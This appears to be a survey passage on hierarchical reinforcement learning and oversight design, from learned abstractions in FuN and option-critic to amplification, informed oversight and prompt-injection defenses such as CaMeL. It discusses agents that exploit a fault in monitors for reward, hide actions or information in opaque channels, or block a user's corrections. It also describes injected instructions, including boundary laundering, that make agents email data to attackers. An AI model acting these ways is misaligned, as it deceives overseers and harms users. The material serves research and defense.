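A designer who writes φ by hand can check it. Dietterich, for example, could go through the taxi's variables and ask whether driving depended on each one. In many newer systems, a neural network learns to turn camera images or sensor readings into a list of numbers, and the manager either works from those numbers or sets its goals in terms of them. These numbers have no labels such as "door open" or "patient asleep", so nobody can go through them in the same way.

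The theorems about abstraction still apply to a learned φ, but each has a condition that someone must verify, because training doesn't. The summary also changes during training. If its fourth number tracks the distance to the kitchen in the first week and the battery level in the third, the Q-values that the manager learned in the first week are no longer valid.

Training also fits the summary to the situations and reward used in training. Suppose the door to the kitchen stays open throughout the parcel robot's training. A φ that omits the door's state loses no reward during training. But if the door is later shut on half of all days, a manager that keeps ordering "go to the kitchen" will fail on those days.

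### Goals as directions in a learned space

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes FuN, a system from DeepMind that applied the feudal design to neural networks and learned to play Atari games from the screen. At each step it works as follows:

1. One network turns the screen image into a list of features, which both the manager and the worker receive.
2. The manager converts the features into its own description of the state, *s*, which is another list of numbers.
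3. Using *s* and its memory of earlier steps, the manager produces a goal, *g*, which is a direction in the space of those descriptions.
4. The system adds up the manager's recent goals and compresses the total into 16 numbers.
5. The worker uses the features and its own memory to produce 16 numbers for each possible action. The better an action's numbers match the goal's, the more likely the agent is to take that action.

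The worker's internal reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matched the manager's directions:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Here *c* is the manager's horizon, which was 10 steps. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. If the goal is (1, 0) and the agent's two-number description changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. It is also 0.6 for a change of (30, 40), because only the direction counts. The researchers chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary point.

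The manager learns from the game's score. If the score is better than the manager predicted, training turns its goal towards the direction in which the agent moved over the next *c* steps, and if the score is worse, away from that direction. This rule assumes that the worker mostly follows the manager's goals. Feudal Q-learning did not assume this, because its managers learned only from steps on which the worker obeyed.

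The researchers chose not to train the manager and worker as a single network because the manager's goals would then have no meaning beyond their effect on the worker. In that design, corrections to the worker's actions would pass back into the goals. The researchers also tested this version, and it did much worse.

FuN departs far from strict information hiding. The manager receives the same features as the worker at every step, so the design hides nothing from it, and if *s* lacks a detail, training dropped it. Information is only partly hidden from the worker, which gets a direction without a reason but also receives the game's score, from which it can learn what the directions are for. A version whose worker received only the internal reward, as Dayan and Hinton required, did worse than the full system but better than the other variants.

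On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, FuN scored up to 2,600 points. A comparison agent without a hierarchy stayed at 400 until it had made about 900 million observations. Two of the moments in the first room that best matched the manager's goals were close to a ladder and a key that earlier researchers had picked as subgoals by hand. This suggests that the goals were meaningful there, but the check covered only one room and was done after training.

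Learning the goal space creates a further problem, because training could improve the match between goals and movements by changing the description *s* without changing the agent's behavior. FuN prevents this by treating *s* as fixed when it adjusts the goals. But *s* still changes during training, so the same direction can mean different things at different stages.

### How learned options collapse

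FuN's manager looks ahead a fixed number of steps. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let training decide how long each option lasts. Their method learns the options' policies, their stopping conditions and the manager's choices together, all from the task's reward and without subgoals. The stopping rule depends on

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

where *Q(s,o)* is the value of continuing with option *o* and *V(s)* is the value of letting the manager choose again. When *A* is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

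In a four-room world, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, where a human designer might also have ended them. After the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options.

The same formula can destroy the hierarchy. If the manager always picks the best option, *V(s)* equals the highest *Q(s,o)*, so *A* can be zero or negative but never positive. Training can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it, so options tend to shrink to a single step. In another common failure, one option solves the whole task by itself. Klissarov and colleagues report that Bacon's team noticed both problems and explained that they arise because single-step actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. The reward gives no reason to prefer longer options.

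Both failures remove the basis for hiding information from the manager. A manager that chooses a new option at every step is in effect controlling the robot's wheels, so it needs the position and heading that a manager choosing whole trips could ignore. If one option does everything, the manager makes no real decisions, so a high score is no evidence that φ is good.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant, the deliberation cost, to *A*. If going to the kitchen is worth 0.86 and going to the corridor 0.84, a robot already on its way to the corridor will switch to the kitchen if the constant is 0.01 but continue if it is 0.03. Someone has to choose the constant for each problem, and Klissarov and colleagues describe finding a more general solution as an open problem.

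Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, question whether the learned stopping rule helped. They prove that if the manager and the stopping test use the same value estimates, training pushes the rule towards stopping every option at every step. They then compare learned stopping with a version that forces every option to stop after one step. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal in a four-room world, with each attempt cut off at 1,000 steps.

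| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Adding options helped a great deal, but it helped just as much when no option lasted longer than one step. Liu and Jing found that a typical option had settled permanently on a wrong action in about 60% of states, because its policy hardly explored. Adding options didn't correct these errors, but it reduced the chance that every option was wrong in the same state from 59% to 4%. In a version with the original reward, making a single option explore during the second half of training cut its average trip from 307 steps to 55.

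During training with the original reward, learned stopping shortened trips by 12% to 24% with two options and lengthened them by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that the manager explores but the stopping test doesn't, so the test can block the manager from trying other options. Their results concern one method, mostly in one small world, but they show how an apparent benefit of hierarchy can come from having spare copies of a faulty policy.

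### A bound for learned subgoals

*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives a training method from a bound on lost reward. A learned function *f* maps each state to a point in a small space, often with two dimensions. Every *c* steps, the manager picks a point as the goal, and the worker earns reward for bringing *f* of the current state close to that point. The manager still sees the full state, so *f* limits only the goals it can set. For example, if *f* dropped the robot's heading, the manager could see that the robot was facing the wall but couldn't set turning round as a goal.

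The simplest version of the bound covers orders that last one step. For every state and every action, there must be some goal that leads the worker to produce nearly the same probabilities for the next state. If these probabilities never differ by more than ε for any event, then

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where π is the best policy the manager can express with these goals and *R*_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε has to be below about 0.005 for the bound to be informative. Orders that last ten steps improve this by a factor of nearly ten, so an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to about 21 out of a possible 100. But ε must then cover every way the agent could behave for ten steps.

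This bound depends on the reward only through its maximum size. If a hospital later added a penalty for waking patients, without raising that maximum, the same goals would still allow a nearly optimal policy. This is a stronger guarantee than an abstraction provides if it preserves only the Q-values for the old reward.

To train *f*, the system also trains a second network that takes the present state and the agent's next *c* actions and predicts a point, *p*, where *f* should place the agent afterwards. Leaving out the weights for different time steps, training minimises

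$$D\big(f(s'),\,p\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\left[e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\,p)}\right]$$

where *D* is a distance, *s′* is the state the agent reached and *s̃* is a state drawn at random from its stored experience. The first term brings the prediction close to the state that followed. The second pushes unrelated states away from the prediction. Without it, *f* could map every state to a single point and make every prediction perfect.

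Nachum and colleagues prove that the bound on lost reward holds if the predictions are accurate to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε²/8 and the worker is the best possible for a slightly modified reward. For an ε of 0.01, the divergence can be at most 0.0000125.

Nobody knows whether a trained system meets this standard. The theorem requires it for every state and every behaviour, but training averages over whatever the agent has stored, so a large error in a rare state may barely change the average. The training loss also differs from the divergence by an unknown constant, so ε can't be determined from the loss, even when the loss is low. Real workers are also imperfect, particularly early on, when the system is learning *f* from the experience they collect.

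In practice, the method was the only one tested that approached the performance of a system given the agent's true coordinates, except in some simple tasks with a moving point. In one task, a simulated ant had to push a small block through a corridor, and the learned *f* responded much more strongly to the block's position than to the ant's. Nachum and colleagues find this sensible because the reward depends mainly on the block. But someone monitoring the task through *f* would learn much less about where the ant had walked, which would matter if the ant could damage something along the way.

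### Guarantees for a map with learned rooms

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest guarantee for a system with learned parts. A person supplies a map of rooms and marks some states as bad, and the agent has to reach a target room without entering any of those states. To pick an exit, the manager needs to know only which room the agent has just entered and which room it came from.

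For the rooms, training produces a φ with a finite number of abstract states, a small model of the transitions between them, and a policy for each exit direction. The worker chooses its actions using only the abstract state. A program then uses the small model to calculate each policy's value, the discounted probability of leaving by the intended exit without entering a bad state. The manager plans with these values as if they were probabilities. If the first room's value is 0.9 and the second's is 0.8, the route through both has a value of 0.72.

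The plan is only as good as the small model, so Delgrange and colleagues measure the model's error. Let *L* be the average difference between the model's probabilities for the next abstract state and the true ones. Then the average gap between predicted and true values in a room is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

The true probabilities are unknown, but the system can estimate an upper limit on *L* by running the policy in a simulator. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, which holds with a chosen confidence and margin of error. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, the formula requires about 15,000 sampled steps. Unlike the bound from Nachum and colleagues, this one can be calculated for a trained system.

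The calculated upper limits on *L* were between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world, and between 0.32 and 0.48 in a world built in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest limit only guarantees a gap of at most 32. The values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them in these experiments. A meaningful guarantee would require an *L* of about 0.01 or less.

Part of the trouble is that the estimate counts unpredictability as error. It is 1 minus the average probability the model gave to what happened. If the next state depends on a fair coin, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated limit is 0.5 even though the true *L* is 0. Both test worlds contained moving adversaries, so the models may have been better than the limits suggest.

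Delgrange and colleagues also directly compared predictions with results. They trained four policies in each world, one for each direction, and reused them without retraining when they added rooms or adversaries.

| World | Reached the target | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid: 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
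| Grid: 49 rooms, 47 adversaries, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom: 8 rooms, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom: 8 rooms, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions were close in Doom but far too high in the grid world, by a factor of more than 40 in the second row. The agent often reached the target there, but much later than the model predicted. Still, a standard learner without a hierarchy struggled to learn the nine-room grid at all.

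Combining the rooms raises the two-door room problem again. During training, the agent may start anywhere in a room, but in use it enters through the doors in the manager's plan, so an average error from training may not apply. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, estimated how the agent enters each room under a manager that chooses at random. The 2025 theorem extends the guarantees to the whole map if training in each room covers every state that the agent may visit under the final plan. It also requires a learned model of how the agent enters rooms, and it contains a constant, *K*, of unspecified size.

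People have to supply a good deal for all this:

- the map, with each room's exits and the target
- a simulator of the rooms
- starting positions varied enough to cover each room
- a label for every bad state

The theorem also assumes that φ never merges a bad state with a harmless one. If the hospital's list of bad states includes collisions but not waking patients, the guarantee doesn't cover waking them. The manager's summary, the current and previous room, comes from the map. Learning happens only within the rooms, so in the system with the strongest guarantee, a person designed that summary.

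### What a narrow channel can carry

A summary or an order may contain more information than people notice. FuN compresses its goals into 16 numbers. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, as is common, the list can hold 512 bits, and fewer than 6 bits are enough to identify one of 50 desks. A manager could pass on a desk's address in an order that seems to contain only a movement, for example by telling its robot to go 2.00 metres south for one desk and 2.01 for the next.

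Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found this kind of hidden content in an image translator (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. The maps have to look like real maps, and the second network has to recover the original photograph from them. A photograph contains far more detail than a map, so the second network can't recover it from an ordinary map.

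The networks met both demands by hiding detail in the map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range, too little to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Chu's team could also make the second network produce any photograph by adding a faint signal to almost any map.

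Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and realistic maps and did not penalise detail too faint for people to see, so the networks could learn to hide information without any intent to deceive. Chu and colleagues warn that any training loss computed through several networks in sequence can have similar effects.

Low-level detail can leak between the levels of a hierarchy when training passes corrections through the channel that connects them. If the network that writes the manager's summary is trained to increase the final reward, the summary will tend to include any detail that helps, whether or not a person reading the numbers would notice. The same applies to the manager's orders when the whole system is trained as one network, a design the FuN paper rejects. A strict feudal design creates less of this pressure because the worker's reward depends only on carrying out the order as the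 designer defined it.

The comparison is limited because CycleGAN's training required the second network to recover the whole photograph, whereas a manager needs little of what its worker observes. The experiment shows that a learned channel can come to carry hidden content without anyone planning it, but not how often this happens in hierarchical agents.

The JPEG result suggests that a designer could check for hidden content by rounding the robot's orders to the nearest 10 centimetres and seeing whether its performance drops. If it does, the worker was relying on finer detail, but that detail could be either legitimate precision or a hidden address. Hidden content can also survive rounding if it is spread over many orders.

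### Subgoals inside a sequence model

A network can also develop a hierarchy without being designed to have one. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in various orders. One set of recordings came from a grid world and the other from a simulated ant. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

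The models nevertheless formed an internal estimate of which square the agent was heading for. A simple classifier could read this estimate from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network updates and passes on. When the researchers changed the goal by altering these numbers halfway through the network, the model produced all the small movements needed to reach the new square.

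They then added a second network, the metacontroller, which acts as a manager with the sequence model as its worker. It reads the residual stream and changes it according to a code, *z*. A switch, β, sets how much of a newly proposed code *z̃* replaces the old one:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

When β is 0, the old order remains, and when β is 1, the new order replaces it. Training rewarded the pair for predicting the recorded actions and penalised the metacontroller for passing on too much information. With the sequence model frozen, β learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoal, although training included no labels for these changes.

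When the researchers trained both networks together, this structure disappeared. For most strengths of the information penalty, the metacontroller issued one order at the start and never changed it, much like the single option that takes over in option-critic. Meaningful orders therefore required both a narrow channel and a worker that had already learned the task's structure and then stayed fixed.

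The team next used reinforcement learning to choose the codes, on tasks that required longer sequences of squares in new orders. The agent got a reward only after completing the whole sequence, which the sequence model alone did about once in a million attempts. Choosing codes led to a high success rate, while all the comparison methods failed to learn the tasks within a million attempts. One of those methods, which issued a new code at every step, started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, so keeping each code for more than one step helped here, unlike in Liu and Jing's experiments.

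The metacontroller reads the worker's internal activity directly, so the design doesn't deliberately hide the worker's details from it. The penalty limits only what the metacontroller sends to the worker. The researchers could recognise the orders as subgoals such as "go to blue" because they had built the tasks from those subgoals. They hope the method will help people interpret and control larger models, but they caution that their success came in a controlled setting. For a large language model, nobody has a list of correct subgoals to compare with the orders.

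### Testing whether a learned summary is benign

To check that a learned summary leaves the task solvable and loses little reward, a designer could train a second manager that sees the full state, give it the same workers and compare results. The comparison should cover each entrance and starting position separately, because the average success rate in the two-door room hid the failures from the west door. The designer could also search for pairs of situations with nearly identical summaries in which the same order has different results.

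A test for concealed harm has to start from a list of outcomes people care about, whether or not the reward includes them. In the hospital, the designer could show a nurse the robot's summary and ask which route the robot should take, then show the nurse the full situation and ask again. The share of cases where the answer changes measures how much the summary conceals. This test can still miss a harm that isn't on the list and that the nurse doesn't recognise.

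A classifier like the one Kobayashi and colleagues used could look for information about the patients' sleep in the summary. Even if it finds some, a person may not be able to read it, just as the dots on the roof were in the map but invisible. The manager may not use it either. If the classifier finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for it to detect.

Detecting rare harms takes many trials. If 300 trips cause no harm, the designer can be 95% confident only that the harm occurs on no more than about 1% of trips. The designer would also have to repeat the tests after further training, which may change the summary.

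High reward in training can't replace these tests. The hospital's robot gets the same reward whether or not its summary includes the sleeping patients, so training does nothing to keep them in the summary, and any penalty on the summary's size favors dropping them.

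## Limiting what an overseer reads to protect it from manipulation

People and language models, unlike an ideal decision-maker, can't always ignore what they read. A persuasive lie, a threat or a hidden instruction may change what they do. Some safety researchers therefore want to limit what an overseer reads, even if this withholds useful facts.

### How one bad input could spread

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to train an AI system on questions too hard for its overseer to answer directly. The overseer splits a question into parts, delegates them to copies of itself and combines their answers. The copies can split their parts again. A model then learns to imitate the whole group's answers, and copies of that model form the group in the next round. Each copy acts as a manager to the copies below it and a worker for the one above.

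A copy of an agent might stop cooperating by chance, say on one day in a million. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano expects a large group to cope with this, because the other copies will still be cooperating. If ten copies fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day about once in 22 billion days. But an attack, Christiano's term for a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, might have the same effect on every copy. For example, if ten copies read the same clever argument for sabotaging the group, all ten may turn to sabotage.

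A corrupted copy can also repeat the argument in its answers, which exposes the copies that read them. A larger group reads more messages, so it is more likely that at least one copy reads an attack. If one message in a million contains an attack and a hard question takes a million messages to answer, that chance is about 63%.

### A short list of permitted inputs

A low-bandwidth overseer responds only to inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers from other copies of itself. The overseer can pass on anything else without reading it, much as the parcel robot carries a sealed parcel. For example, an overseer asked which of two contracts is cheaper would see the question and two labels, A and B. It could ask one copy for the price in A and another for the price in B, and those copies would split the contracts into smaller pieces. A high-bandwidth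 overseer would instead spend between 15 minutes and a day reading as much of the contracts as it could.

Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs contains no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between these numbers attacks would start to appear. The table converts both numbers into more familiar units. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

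| Unit | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Words of ordinary English, at about 2.6 bits each | 10 | 38 |
| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 21 |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Ordinary English allows more words because the context makes most of them fairly predictable. Even so, the safer limit is about one short sentence.

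The lower number is also roughly what people could test. Christiano estimates that one person inventing a query every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people could produce 2 million. He suspects that if they looked for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so their year's work would equal 20 million to 2 billion random queries. At the faster rate, matching 10³⁰ random queries would take them about 5 × 10²⁰ years. Christiano would be surprised if the smaller search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but he bases this on intuition rather than an actual search.

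### Parts that don't reveal their purpose

The limit only helps if the group can break long questions into short ones. Christiano measures the complexity of a query *Q* as

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

where *μ(Q)* is the probability that a particular random process would produce *Q*. A query that comes up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. Half of the time, the process generates a larger question and then picks one of the parts that arise in answering it.

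Suppose every question has 16 parts. The process then reaches a particular part through a question *Q* with probability *μ(Q)* × 1/2 × 1/16, or *μ(Q)*/32. If more than 32 equally likely questions share that part, the part is more probable than any one of those questions, and therefore simpler. "When did this event happen?" easily meets this condition, since it could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu or thousands of other topics.

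A part is therefore reliably simpler if nobody could guess the larger question from it. Dayan and Hinton withheld the higher task from workers to keep their state spaces small. Here the reason to withhold it is that a part that reveals the higher task may still carry the complexity that could make the part dangerous. Christiano is sure that his definition of complexity isn't right and expects somebody to find a better one.

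### A lookup table that recognises cats

If the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. A table of 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years to fill at 30 seconds an entry. At 100 bytes an entry, it would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Anyone who doubts that a task could be done by repeatedly consulting such a table should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. The person's judgement enters only through the separate entries, so any further ability has to come from how the system combines them. Christiano calls the overseer "impoverished" for this reason and leaves open whether enough copies of it could reason about anything a larger mind could.

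Recognising a picture seems a hard case, since 6 grey pixels don't show much. Christiano has played three rounds of a game that suggests how to do it, in which two debaters see an image and try to convince a judge who can't see it. One might say the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters still disagree when they get down to the colour of one pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

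Building an answer up from the pixels takes far more work than tracing a disputed claim down to them. Suppose an image has a million pixels and each claim rests on ten simpler ones. Debaters who can see the image need to follow only one disputed claim down through six levels. A group in which nobody sees the image may have to start from all million pixels. Three informal games also provide little evidence about images where the difference between two answers is subtle.

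### Knowledge that doesn't come in pieces

Some abilities may be lost when a task is divided among copies. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from many sentences how French corresponds to English, but may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If each copy sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

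Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes the group can learn to use outside knowledge, including that of human experts, even if none of its members has it. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that the loss may extend to knowing how to help someone. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. To help someone, people build a picture of what that person means and wants, mostly without being able to explain how. An overseer that sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a request was ambiguous.

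Dai also doubts that outside experts would solve the problem. Experts who read a task in large pieces can be corrupted just as the overseer could, but they can't apply the missing knowledge if they read it only in small pieces. If the system learns most of what it needs from outside, it isn't clear what the group of literal-minded copies adds to ordinary machine learning.

In the discussion that follows, Dai asks about an AI that is told to make money and hacks into its user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano regards this as incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He believes that a competent agent would avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't stop the user from correcting the agent later. This distinction reduces what low-bandwidth oversight has to achieve, but it doesn't remove Dai's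 objection, because an overseer still needs to know something about people to recognise which actions would take control away from them.

### A split that changes the aim

A group can also go wrong when nobody in it has read anything harmful. Christiano gives the example of a group that wants to help a user and asks one copy "What does the user want?", then asks another "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions are short and seem innocent, but the second copy treats the first copy's guess as settled.

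For example, suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its user wants a file deleted. The right choice is worth 10, and deleting the file by mistake is worth −30. Asking the user first always leads to the right choice but reduces its value by 1. If the second copy receives only the conclusion that the user wants the file deleted, it values deleting at 10 and asking at 9, so it deletes the file. If it also receives the 80% figure, it values deleting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and asking still at 9, so it asks.

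A more capable system might go further and prevent the user from correcting it, since by its own estimate of the user's values a correction would make things worse. Christiano suggests asking instead what the system should do, given its best guess about the user's values. Dai had assumed that the original version already accounted for uncertainty. Christiano replied that accounting for uncertainty isn't enough, because the system also has to keep treating its estimate as a guess at somebody's actual values, and to reject any step that would stop a person from interfering. He isn't certain that every copy can do this throughout a long chain of questions.

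Limiting the overseer's inputs doesn't protect against this failure, since every message in the example is short enough to pass. Testing each entry in the lookup table wouldn't reveal it either, because the harm comes from the combination of entries. Christiano says that whoever designs the splits would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem, and he considers this an open theoretical question.

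### A judge that knows less than the agent

In many versions of amplification, the overseer also scores the model's work, and the model learns to get high scores. The Arbital article *Informed oversight* formalises the difficulty this creates. An agent A produces an output *y*, and an overseer B with utility function *U* gives it a reward *B(y)*. If *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to A, then A does best by B's standards when it maximises its reward. Efficiency here requires that A know nothing that would let it predict where B's score is too high.

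Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever the monitors on its network show no intrusion. Honest defence keeps the monitors clear 80% of the time. The agent discovers a fault that keeps them clear whether or not anyone has broken in. Exploiting the fault earns an average reward of 1 and honest defence earns 0.8, so training favours exploiting the fault. An overseer much more intelligent than the agent could still make this mistake, because it doesn't know about the fault.

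Giving no reward for anything the overseer doesn't understand is safer, but it rules out actions that work for reasons nobody can easily discover. *Informed oversight* also describes an attempt to solve the problem by showing the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its output. The overseer then has the agent's information, provided it understands how the agent's mind works. But the reasoning is a long input that might contain an attack, which is the risk that limiting the overseer to low bandwidth was meant to avoid.

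Christiano hopes that the group can know things that no single member knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he tries to define a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A group with this property could recognise the fault in the monitors even if each copy saw only a few words about it. Nobody has shown that a group of low-bandwidth overseers would have this property. Without it, limiting what the overseer reads makes it easier to fool, even though it also makes it harder to persuade.

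### Hiding the judge from the model

The opposite approach is to withhold information from the model instead of the overseer. A model trained to answer questions could learn to answer honestly or to predict what a human judge would say. Predicting the judge earns the same reward when the judge is right and more when the judge is wrong. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he asks whether training could prevent it by telling the model little about people or about how training works.

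Christiano doubts it, mainly because the information leaks. Anything people make gives clues about how they think, and the questions and answers used in training give more. A model that picks up some of this information could end up with a policy somewhere between honest answering and prediction. He also objects to relying on "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on an increasingly capable system never working out a fixed set of facts. He prefers methods that work even if the model understands people and its own training well. A language model that learns from human writing already has much of the information this approach would have to hide.

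Checking whether the hiding had worked would also be hard. A designer could train a second network to look for facts about people in the model's internal numbers. But according to the discussion of Christiano's post, that network would have to start with no information about people. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a fact it produced came from the model or was already in the second network.

An advantage of limiting the overseer's inputs is that ordinary software can enforce the limit. A program can check that a message is on a permitted list before the overseer sees it, but it cannot stop a model from drawing conclusions.

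### Planners that never read the email

Software engineers have built systems on a similar principle to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. If an assistant can delete messages, an email that tells it to delete them all may make it do so.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as sending email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits the controller, an ordinary program. A request to summarise the latest email works as follows:

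1. The privileged model orders the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. It then orders a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
4. The privileged model orders the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names VAR1 and VAR2, so it passes data on without reading it, like the low-bandwidth overseer. It does read the user's request in full, because the design treats the user as trusted, and the protection fails if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious message.

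Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may see a result from the quarantined model if the controller has checked that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison has also described a design in which a sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant, which takes one bit per file. An attacker who wrote a file can get it wrongly included, but can't use that bit to send a new instruction.

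Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary might also contain a message to the user, such as a request to copy a block of scrambled private data into a website.

### What a fixed plan guarantees

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the separation further. The planner writes its whole plan as a short program before the system fetches any data. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text.

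Suppose a user wants meeting notes sent to Bob, whose address is in the notes. The plan is to fetch the notes, extract the address and send the email. An injection in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The notes then go to the attacker even though the plan is correct.

CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how a rule checks these labels whenever the plan calls a tool, then allows or blocks the call. If only employees may read the notes and the address belongs to an outsider, a suitable rule stops the email. Unlike the protection against new steps, which is built into the design, protection against false values depends on somebody having written the right rule.

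Isolation reduces what the system can do. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, tests CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks.

| Result on AgentDojo | CaMeL | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 195 of 629 | 356 of 629 |

None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. A competitor ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so the figures may understate what a well-tuned version can do.

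Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to be better at writing plans for data they haven't seen.

### Untrusted text that turns into an order

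CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and its tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail in a hierarchy even when every agent runs CaMeL.

The researchers asked a manager to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One worker fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached that worker's planner or the manager's. But the manager's program inserted the summary into its order to a second worker, which handled messages. The second worker's planner treated the order as a trusted request from its user and followed the planted instruction it contained, adding a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

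The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for any tool's output and can ask for one tool's output to be used as another's input.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every order into two parts. The worker's planner reads a message that must not depend on any tool's output, while the data are passed separately as named values that the planner can't see. The interpreter enforces the split. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo with managers and workers. Each figure is based on 949 attacks.

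| Model | No isolation | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each agent, every attack that got through CaMeL was a case of boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, the repair lowered the success rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

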